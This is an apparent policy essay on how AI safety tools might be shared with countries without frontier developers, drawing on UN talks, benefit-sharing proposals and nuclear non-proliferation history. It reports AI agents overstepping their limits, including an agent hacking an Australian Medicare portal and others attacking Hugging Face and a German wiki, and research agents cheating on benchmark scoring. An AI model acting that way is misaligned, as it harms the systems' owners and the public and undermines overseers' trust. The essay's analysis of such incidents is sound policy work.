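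During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the US and China also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents and planned another round of talks for November, Business Standard reports. Shrivastava objected that India and other countries should be part of any consultation that leads to rules. The objection has some force for safety tools, because a warning shared between Washington and Beijing might not reach a third country that runs the same model.

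### What the United Nations dialogue decided

Every UN member could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its aims include building capacity in developing countries, according to *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026), a preview by the news agency ANI. The agenda also included the first assessment by the UN's scientific panel.

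The General Assembly created the Dialogue as a forum for discussion, so it could not supply the expertise that the panel had found most countries lack. Its formal output is a summary by the co-chairs, and it took no decision that obliges anyone to pay for testers, share tools or open a model to inspection.

Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's minister of state for external affairs, told the meeting that it was a "deciding forum". He also said that the global South must close its capacity gaps before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for this. The Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027, cannot make governments or companies contribute to the fund.

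### Has free availability led to use?

The open tools ask almost nothing of their users, and the arrangements with conditions reach far fewer people.

| Arrangement | Who may use it | What it asks in return | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted AI Commons | Anyone, once it opens | Nothing | India hosts the secretariat; contributors pay for their own tools |
| Inspect | Anyone | Keeping the copyright notice | British government; users pay to run models |
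| ROOST | Anyone | Little beyond ordinary open-source terms | Technology companies and foundations |
| OECD catalogue | Anyone, on each tool's own terms | Nothing for browsing | OECD, and the makers of the tools |
| Network of safety institutes | Members run the tests; anyone may read published results | Staff time, translations and test data | Each member government |
| Global South network | Its members, with benchmarks and guidelines that others could use | Joint research | Members, with help from Microsoft |
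| Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Defensive use and shared lessons | Anthropic at first, then the user |
| American AI Exports Program | Buyers of approved packages | The purchase price | Buyer, sometimes with American public loans |

It is much harder to tell who uses the open tools. The best-known outside users of Inspect, such as METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, are specialist evaluators in the United States and Britain. They had the staff to test models before Inspect existed, and the software saved them work. Download counts are weak evidence of who else uses the tools, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly and a person who installs a tool may never finish a test.

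India is a useful case because it has far more resources for AI work than most countries. Its government had provided more than 38,000 graphics processors for AI work by early 2026 and planned to add 20,000, according to Kulkarni. The IndiaAI Mission had 13 projects on safe and trusted AI under way in October. Yet Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, said that month that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

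Vatsa's claim sounds too sweeping. *Driving Social Good with AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a panel at the summit, reports a speaker's complaint that several Indian organisations were wasting scarce resources by each building similar evaluation tools. Both complaints could be true if these groups made tools for their own use and none of the tools has become a common standard. In that case India's problem is poor coordination more than a lack of free software, and a working Commons could help.

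Another reason for low use, according to Ravindran, is that developers and governments do not yet understand well what safety means in the global South and lack datasets and benchmarks for testing AI systems there. Inspect can run a test in any language, but somebody has to write the questions. A translated English test may still miss local problems. For example, a list of slurs from the United States will not catch insults about caste.

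Some of the missing tests may come from industry. At the summit, 13 companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to work with local groups on datasets and benchmarks for languages with little digital text. Singh and Ravindran report that the organisers kept the commitments light and that two companies declined to sign. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate test, is also working on test suites for underrepresented languages. Ravindran adds that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia welcomed the idea of the Commons, which is encouraging but does not commit them to anything.

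The 22 endorsements and the long lists of tools could be as poor a measure of actual use as signed licences were for the Medicines Patent Pool. A better measure for a published test is the number of public bodies that have used it on a system their citizens rely on.

The companies that signed the New Delhi commitments also promised that by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, they would publish statistics on how people use AI. Those statistics should show which countries depend most on which kinds of AI. The Commons' secretariat could collect similar figures on safety tools with little effort by asking contributors which public bodies have used their tools, and in which languages.

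## What could countries without frontier developers give in return?

Indonesia could bargain over influenza because WHO's laboratories needed its viruses. Few countries hold anything that an AI developer needs as badly. Some writers think countries without frontier developers should instead offer promises, for example to regulate AI at home and help keep dangerous systems from spreading. Others think nobody should charge for safety tools. Still others expect companies to spread the tools anyway as they sell AI.

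### Access in return for rules

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of states led by the United States and its allies and open to most countries that accept its rules. Members that gain most from AI would share benefits with the rest, especially in the global South. All members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home and help keep the chips and data centres that frontier AI needs away from states outside the club.

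Countries without frontier developers could agree to regulate AI, and the shared benefits are meant to compensate them for that burden. Control over chips would stop countries outside the agreement from undercutting its members. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Recipients would choose the benefits that suit them, such as cheaper access to models, help with adapting them, training or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to hardware and software.

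Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a state could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, suggests giving allies monitored access to unreleased models if they take steps against the spread of AI weapons. Another possible benefit it lists is letting other states add their own tests to those run on American frontier models before release. Kenya, for example, could add questions in Kiswahili, which would cost a developer very little.

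*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, argues that most states will refuse binding rules if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The proposed rules would cover only extreme risks, from models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and with proven capabilities far beyond those of earlier models. In return for accepting these rules, countries would get help with adapting open models and shared regional computing centres.

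A country with no frontier developer gives up little by signing such rules. Malawi could promise never to train an untested model of that size, but it was not going to train one anyway, so the promise is worth little to others. The same promise is worth more from a country that could host a foreign developer's data centres or resell chips.

These plans mostly offer chips, models, computing power and money. Even Stauffacher, who firmly supports the trade, leaves shared methods for evaluation and red-teaming out of it. Stauffacher puts them in a separate, voluntary layer of cooperation because states have their own practical reasons to adopt them, but does want development aid to cover training in model evaluation.

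### Giving the tools away

The case for free provision starts from Blomquist and colleagues' public-good argument, since a price that deters one country leaves others exposed. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) adds the moral claim that everyone is entitled to a material benefit from advanced technology, partly because it grew out of knowledge that people built collectively.

Promises made in return for safety methods are also hard to enforce. Suppose a government breaks a promise about chips, and the holder responds by cutting off a tool that finds weaknesses in hospital computers. Criminals could then break into those computers more easily and use them to attack others, including people in the holder's own country. The other government could predict that the holder would hesitate to cut off the tool for this reason. If the holder refused to sell chips instead, it would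 lose only the sale.

This seems right for tools that anyone can copy, though somebody still has to pay experienced testers. Free tools can also come with conditions that protect people from the tools themselves, such as a promise to store a hazardous test set securely, but not with demands for something in return, such as a promise to stop buying Chinese equipment.

### Leaving it to sales and exports

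Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit-sharing may be redundant if market forces spread AI quickly enough. Software is easier to distribute than machinery, and growing populations and incomes make poorer countries more attractive to sellers.

Rivalry between exporters strengthens the case, because a health ministry that can choose between an American and a Chinese supplier can ask both for better safeguards. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the American government to back useful AI applications so that other countries see the United States as their preferred partner. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that the contest will depend largely on which power innovates and spreads its AI fastest.

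Buyers get the safety features built into a product. They are much less likely to get an independent test of it, because the seller gains little from a test that its own chatbot might fail. Sales in a small language may also bring in too little revenue to justify separate safety work. And sales contracts do not protect people who never bought anything, as Australia discovered in 2026.

### The Oxford framework

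Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, combine parts of these positions. The 19 authors wrote for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Their framework for sharing AI's gains "under conditions of safety" has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains
- technology transfer, together with the training and institutions to use it
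- non-proliferation, meaning that dangerous capabilities do not spread

The framework requires recipient countries, which it calls the Global Majority, to be ready to use what they receive and to accept limits on dangerous capabilities. *Voice and Access in AI*, an earlier paper from the Oxford group, gives an idea of what readiness involves: wider internet access, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. These are investments in the country itself, so they seem less like something given in return than O'Keefe's rules do. But the poorest countries may be unable to afford them without first receiving the transfer that these investments are meant to prepare them for.

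*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published before the New Delhi summit, proposes specific projects. India's public supercomputers could host multilingual models and be used to train officials from partner countries. Patent pools could ease access to important AI techniques. Researchers from the Global Majority would lead a review of AI's benefits and harms in their own countries, where disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling do disproportionate and poorly documented damage. Through this review, the recipient countries would supply knowledge that frontier developers lack.

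The technology-transfer and non-proliferation pillars can conflict. The post called for the summit's signatories to commit to open-weight models, which nobody can recall if they prove dangerous. To address this, it proposed open licensing with safeguards, but that would not stop someone who ignores the licence. Sharing low-risk safety methods avoids the conflict because it transfers technology without weakening non-proliferation.

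Two later proposals also treat poorer countries as more than recipients or customers. ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) recommends that the G7 recognise these countries as active partners and fund programmes that transfer knowledge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, modelled on the technology-transfer provisions in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

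### What these countries hold

In 2025 Wiaterek and Snoeij called for research into the bargaining power of Global Majority states. Countries without frontier developers could offer five things, some of which a developer or its government would miss much more than others.

| Offer | What the other side gains | Can the country withhold it? | Bargaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Early warning of faults in real use | Yes, but it hurts itself | Low as a threat, high as an exchange |
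| Tests in under-served languages | Evidence about users the developer understands poorly | Yes, until somebody publishes them | Moderate |
| Evaluation sites | Clinics, schools or offices where testers can watch a system in use | Yes, though other countries can offer similar sites | Low to moderate |
| Market access | Revenue | Yes for public purchases, less easily for online use | High for India, low for a small country alone |
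| Minerals and energy | Materials for chips, power and land for data centres | Yes | High, but mostly for other purposes |

Language tests are fairly hard to replace because they need local speakers, but a country has no exclusive right to its language. If Tanzania refused to share a Kiswahili test, a developer could hire Kenyans to write one, much as a skincare company can get a plant from whichever country offers the easiest terms.

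Evaluation sites are easier to replace. A developer that wants to see how nurses use a diagnostic chatbot can find a willing hospital in many countries. Patients should not have to accept more risk so that their government has something to trade. A site gives a country more bargaining power if it offers something unusual, such as a clinic that works in four languages with an unreliable internet connection.

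Offering market access works best for large buyers. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that India was a key growth market for Google as well as OpenAI. Smaller countries would have to buy together, and the Oxford post suggests that coalitions form around shared needs instead of along the usual division between North and South. Ten education ministries that jointly bought a tutoring system could insist on the right to test it.

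Minerals and energy give leverage, but the countries that have them generally want investment, chips or military protection in return. CNAS recommends building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, provided that there are security safeguards and that they do not overtake the United States in computing power. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. A government negotiating a deal of this size could also ask for training for its AI testers, at almost no extra cost to the other side.

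Hosting data centres is also risky. Stauffacher reports that in June 2026 attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf because one side in a war was using their computing power. Banking, payments and transport failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting.

### The Medicare portal

Australia has no frontier developer. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to another, Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent hacked into a statistics portal and took public and non-public files. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

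The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The direct harm was small, but the warning took a very long time to arrive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and texts the government released to parliament.

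| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

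OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone at Services Australia, and Australian officials then took nine days to tell their own safety institute. During those months, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, warned the public about AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The warning came five weeks after an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal.

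Earlier notice would have let Services Australia close the hole sooner. A report from the agency could also have helped OpenAI. If someone there had spotted the intrusion on the day and known whom to call, OpenAI might have learned what its own agent had done up to 54 days earlier. Developers sometimes need outsiders to tell them about such incidents. In the Hugging Face case, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed its agent's days of hacking only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew.

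Outsiders cannot assume that developers will volunteer what they know. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters broke the story. Some employees said they had known for weeks.

None of this gives a country much power to make threats. A government that refused to report an attack by an AI agent would mostly prolong the attack on itself. Australia's leverage came instead from its power to make law, and the breach strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

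Developers and governments could exchange incident information on equal terms. Developers would report their agents' intrusions to a named office in each country within a few days, and governments would report suspected agents to the developer just as fast. Poorer countries would need help to report that quickly, since even Services Australia, which has a round-the-clock security centre, took a day and a half to notice the email.

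### When are the conditions worth accepting?

A country gains from a trade for restricted tools only if they beat what it can get free by more than the conditions cost. Let *R* be the yearly value to the country of the restricted tools and *F* the value of the free substitutes. *C* is the yearly cost of the conditions, and *q* is the chance that the holder keeps its promise. A country that pays for the conditions whether or not the tools arrive should join if

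*q* × (*R* − *F*) > *C*.

The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars a year for an imaginary country.

| | *R* | *F* | *q* | Expected gain | *C* | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable holder | 12 | 7 | 100% | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Unreliable holder | 12 | 7 | 50% | 2.5 | 3 | No |
| Better free tools | 12 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 3 | No |
| Better free tools, lighter conditions | 12 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 1 | Yes |

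The restricted tools are worth $12 million in every row, so a holder that looks only at the quality of its own tools will misjudge who wants them.

Holders have given countries reason to use a low *q*. Early in 2025 the American government issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced AI chips. That May, before the rule had taken effect, the Carnegie Endowment reported that the new administration intended to repeal it. A country that had tightened its security to get better treatment might have done so for nothing. Stauffacher also says that much of the global South thinks the nuclear powers never fully delivered the peaceful technology they promised in the non-proliferation treaty, and that access to AI must be "real, funded, and early".

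*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests some remedies, such as starting with small, reversible exchanges, or putting valuable resources in escrow so that whoever breaks the deal loses them. It also warns that these may fail if one state gets so far ahead with AI that it could break any agreement with little harm to itself.

The conditions can also become more burdensome after a country has joined. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to force policies on weaker ones, which is easier once a regulator depends on a foreign tool. O'Keefe expects a club of this kind to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions. If a country had to turn down that aid to join, it should count the loss as part of *C*.

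### Safety research at four dollars an hour

Free substitutes are improving, and countries may soon be able to make some of their own. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 do safety research on ten faults in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, obeying jailbreaks and revealing private information.

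For each fault, the system first surveyed the research literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result on public benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. The system threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

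The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements also showed up on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to write down an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents took the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

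Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, roughly what the team pays one human researcher for six and a half hours, plus the cost of the graphics processors. A university in Ghana could afford that, and could use the agents to repair an open-weight tutoring chatbot without asking any developer for its secret methods.

It could not repair a closed chatbot this way, because the method requires changing the model's weights. It would also still buy its agents from a frontier developer, though as an ordinary customer that has made no promises about chips. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training, and they measured general ability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions.

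The approach may also work on larger models. In an early experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and raised its score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Some of the training recipes that developers guard may therefore become much less useful in negotiations.

Publishing research seems to help anyone who works this way. In a test on one fault, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. This is only weak evidence for open release, because each condition was run once.

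In the invented example, cheap agents move a country from the first row towards the third, where it turns the trade down. Cheap agents also increase the value of some of what poorer countries hold. The agents need a benchmark to work towards, and Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over to others. They expect people to choose or build the tests while agents search for the methods. For new faults that have no test, they suggest software that could turn a few recorded examples into a test.

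A health ministry in Nigeria might have records of fifty conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous malaria advice in Hausa. With the patients' names removed, these would provide the examples that such software would need, and a developer in California would struggle to collect them. The ministry could reasonably ask for a year of help from the developer's testers in exchange. It should probably share the conversations even if the developer refuses, because its own citizens are getting the advice.

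## How can misuse be policed once a method has been shared?

WHO's influenza contracts and the Nagoya Protocol mostly settle who gets a share of the gains, and do little about a recipient who wants to do harm. Civilian nuclear cooperation has faced that problem since the 1950s, because a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Suppliers gave countries the technology in return for a promise not to build weapons with it, and an international agency sent inspectors to check.

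Inspectors can do this partly because uranium and plutonium are physical materials they can weigh. An AI safety method is usually a file, and copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### Reactors in exchange for a promise

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. His Atoms for Peace programme sent equipment and information to hospitals, schools and research institutes around the world. The Soviet Union and several European states also helped other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful uses and police them. According to *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’* (Brown, 2012), the agency uses safeguards to verify that nobody is misusing civil facilities to pursue weapons or diverting nuclear material to undeclared uses.

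The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The article does not exclude plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel. These plants can make material for reactors or bombs, so a government can come close to having a weapon without breaking the treaty.

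Nuclear inspectors traditionally checked the sites listed in a government's own declaration. Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built a secret weapons programme at other sites. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* recounts how the programme's discovery in 1991 led the IAEA and its members to strengthen safeguards. Many countries now let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, still doubts that the system could react fast enough if a country moved material into a military programme.

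### The reactor behind India's 1974 test

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada and the United States each provided half of the first load of fuel, and the United States also supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised to use all of it only for peaceful purposes, according to a 2006 Carnegie Endowment analysis.

The suppliers and India disagreed about what the promise meant. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal. It also reports that India insisted on being free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including nuclear explosions, which some engineers at the time hoped to use for mining and digging canals. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not accept such an explosion as peaceful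 research, according to *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable about the test.

In May 1974, India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium it had extracted from CIRUS fuel rods. It has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010.

The suppliers had been worried for years. Canada had learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear device. But they had already delivered the reactor, and because India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty gave them no right to inspect.

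In response to India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to hold back the most sensitive equipment, used for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those supplied by other countries. The group adopted the same condition only in 1992. In 2008 it exempted India because the United States wanted closer relations with the country.

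### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Political scientists disagree about how typical India's case was. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann concludes that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

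The same journal published *Correspondence* (2010), a reply to Fuhrmann by Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, and Fuhrmann's response. In his own research, Kroenig blames the spread of nuclear weapons on a narrower kind of help, such as exports of technology for extracting plutonium. Philipp Bleek's statistical models supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig. In some, countries that received civilian nuclear help were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though Bleek suspected an unmeasured factor explained this.

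Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own aid to its members. For each country and year from 1972 to 2000, they recorded whether the country had a weapons programme and how many IAEA projects it had on the nuclear fuel cycle, such as finding uranium, making fuel and running reactors. They controlled for military disputes, rivals with nuclear weapons, the size of the economy and other factors.

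When the number of fuel-cycle projects rose from the average of 0.7 to 4.1, a typical country's predicted chance of having a weapons programme in a given year rose from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country in Iran's position in 2000, a similar rise in projects added 12 percentage points to that chance. Agreements between pairs of countries no longer had a clear effect once the study counted IAEA projects.

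Countries that already want a bomb may ask for more fuel-cycle help, which would produce the same pattern. Brown and Kaplow therefore looked at timing. Projects tended to increase before a weapons programme began, and this held when they looked three years back, though with weaker statistical support. This suggests the aid itself made weapons programmes somewhat more likely. A former inspector also told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that IAEA projects had helped to develop.

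*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) offers the strongest counter-evidence. It lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons. Of the five countries that started an energy programme before they sought a bomb, only Argentina already had a working power reactor. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but they also attract inspectors and spies and give suppliers something to withhold. Only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear power.

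Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, adds that foreign ties can weaken a weapons programme from inside. Yugoslavia received generous help from both Cold War blocs at a time when controls were minimal. Its scientists could then find work abroad or press their own views at home, and the programme collapsed.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Miller counts power reactors, while Fuhrmann also counts training and research reactors such as CIRUS. Nuclear assistance can make weapons easier to build, while dependence on suppliers gives a state more to lose if it is caught. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, judged that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of the link between civilian power and weapons, and later studies have not settled the question.

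Brown and Kaplow's result supports judging each AI method by how close it comes to the dangerous step. Fuel-cycle work made up less than 6% of IAEA project spending in 2010, so a ban on the riskiest projects would have left most of the aid in place. Yugoslavia's experience suggests a different risk, which is that a ministry may train good AI testers and then lose them to the developers they are supposed to test.

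### Counting uranium and counting files

An IAEA inspector works much like an auditor. For each plant, the inspector compares the records with what is physically there:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends with 97 kg, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

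The method has limits even for metals. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, ten times the threshold. Canada's nuclear regulator warned in 1972 that somebody could divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

The calculation always gives zero for a file, because a laboratory that copies a hazardous test set a thousand times still has the original when the inspector arrives. The copies give off no radiation and fit on a memory card. Inspection could still help with the large data centres that train AI models, which are as visible as factories, but a recipient can leak a test without a data centre.

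Holders can use two techniques to make leaks easier to trace, though neither recovers the leaked file. In the first, the owner of a test set writes eight of the questions in two equivalent wordings. Choosing one wording for each question gives 2⁸ = 256 versions, enough to give each of 200 institutions its own. If a copy turns up online, the owner can tell from the wordings which institution received it. The owner can also include a unique string of characters, known as a canary. If a model later completes the string, its developer probably trained it on the material. But two recipients who compare their copies can find the questions that differ, and a canary works only if nobody deletes it.

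### Five ways to police AI safety methods

Because nobody can count the copies, holders need other ways to control what recipients do. Each has different strengths.

| Control | Does it detect misuse? | Can the holder undo the sharing? | Does it work across borders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms on an open release | Rarely | No | On paper, but the holder may have to sue in each country |
| Vetting of users | No; it screens people beforehand | It can refuse further copies | Yes, if someone can check foreign applicants |
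| Monitored access | Often, though sometimes late | Yes, for future use | Yes, while the user depends on the owner's servers |
| National institutes as custodians | Yes, if outsiders audit them | Partly; partners can stop sending updates | Through agreements between institutes |
| Duties on companies that sell AI | Only in products on sale | It can suspend sales, but not recall downloads | It binds foreign sellers, but not users abroad |

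#### Licences

Courts enforce open licences for ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about software for model railways, an American appeals court held that a programmer could sue a company for copyright infringement because it had used his free code without keeping the credits the licence required. The breach was easy to prove because anyone could compare the two programs.

A licence that forbids certain uses is much harder to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off. The breach came to light only because the researchers had published a paper about it. Within days, Meta announced that American defence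 agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

There is no well-known case of a developer winning in court against someone who broke a use restriction on an open model, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. A licence can still influence a hospital or bank that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it is worth attaching one to a method such as a content filter.

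#### Vetting

Meta had already tried vetting in February 2023, when it offered its original LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model was already spreading. Vetting had let Meta screen applicants but gave it no control over the file after release.

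The IAEA's aid programme shows how vetting can become a formality. According to former officials whom Brown and Kaplow interviewed, the safeguards department reviewed aid projects only after the event until 2005. One official who then flagged several projects as risky recalled that the reviewers were stunned, because nobody had flagged anything before and they had no plan for responding. Member states also received little information. Of 1,565 projects that the American government identified as possible risks between 1998 and 2006, only 3% came with more than a title.

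*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, discusses whether one body should both spread a technology and police its misuse, as the IAEA does. The IAEA's record suggests separating the two roles, at least for hazardous material, because staff whose job is to spread a technology have an incentive to approve new projects.

Vetting by sellers can work better when they check the order as well as the customer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA to order, screens both. An order for part of a dangerous virus triggers a review even if the customer has good credentials. An AI institute could do the same, sending a university bias tests at once but asking more questions if it requests the hazardous biology tests. But a buyer who fails the check can try a DNA company outside the consortium, and a single careless holder could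 leak a test set.

#### Monitored access

Companies that monitor their own servers have caught misuse. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them and warned the targets.

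The Anthropic case also shows that detection can come late. The attackers posed as employees of a security company running defensive tests, and they broke into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. A safety institute that offers hacking tests would face the same deception, because honest and dishonest users would give the same reason for wanting the tests.

Privacy limits monitoring too. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had not discovered this itself because it does not normally look at what customers store. A regulator testing a chatbot on patients' records would want the same privacy, so the test's owner would see less of how the test was used.

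#### Custodians

A trusted institute in each country could hold the sensitive methods, run them for local regulators and keep a log. Nuclear safeguards work similarly, in that each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material and the IAEA checks them. The outside check matters because the government itself may misuse the material. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from the CIRUS reactor, and the natural custodian of that plutonium would have been the country's atomic energy department, which helped build the device.

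For AI, institutes could audit one another's logs each year. They would notice if, for example, somebody had run a hacking test 5,000 times against one power company's systems. An institute that hid its logs could lose access to new tests, though it would keep the old ones.

A custodian's role can also change when its government changes. In June 2025 the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a narrower, more commercial role. Any foreign regulator that depended on it had no say in the change. At least two institutes should therefore hold each method.

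#### Duties on sellers

Governments can impose duties when a company sells an AI system, as Love proposes for pandemic products. These duties reach foreign companies. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI stop serving ChatGPT to people in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy information and age checks.

The same authority ordered restrictions on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had released the weights of its main model openly, and Italians could still download them. Sales duties can therefore punish a company that refuses to repair its chatbot, but they do little against a person who misuses a safety method, because that person may have nothing to sell.

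### The cost of keeping a gate

Monitored access scores best on reversal because the recipient keeps needing the owner. Miller's argument about nuclear fuel rests on the same fact. If *G* is what a recipient gains from misuse, *d* is the chance that the owner notices, and *L* is what the recipient loses when the owner cuts it off, a recipient who cares only about gain will behave if

*d* × *L* > *G*.

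Suppose a recipient gains 4 by misusing a method, and the owner notices half the time and then stops providing any service or updates. A recipient that relies on a monitoring service worth 20 over the next few years expects to lose 10, so it complies. A recipient that already has a copy of the file and would lose only updates worth 2 expects to lose 1, so it doesn't. Better detection would not deter the second recipient, because it would lose only 2 even if the owner always noticed.

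But an honest recipient also faces the loss of 20 whenever the owner changes its mind. An open release protects an honest ministry in Malawi from that loss, but it also means that nobody can take the method away from a criminal.

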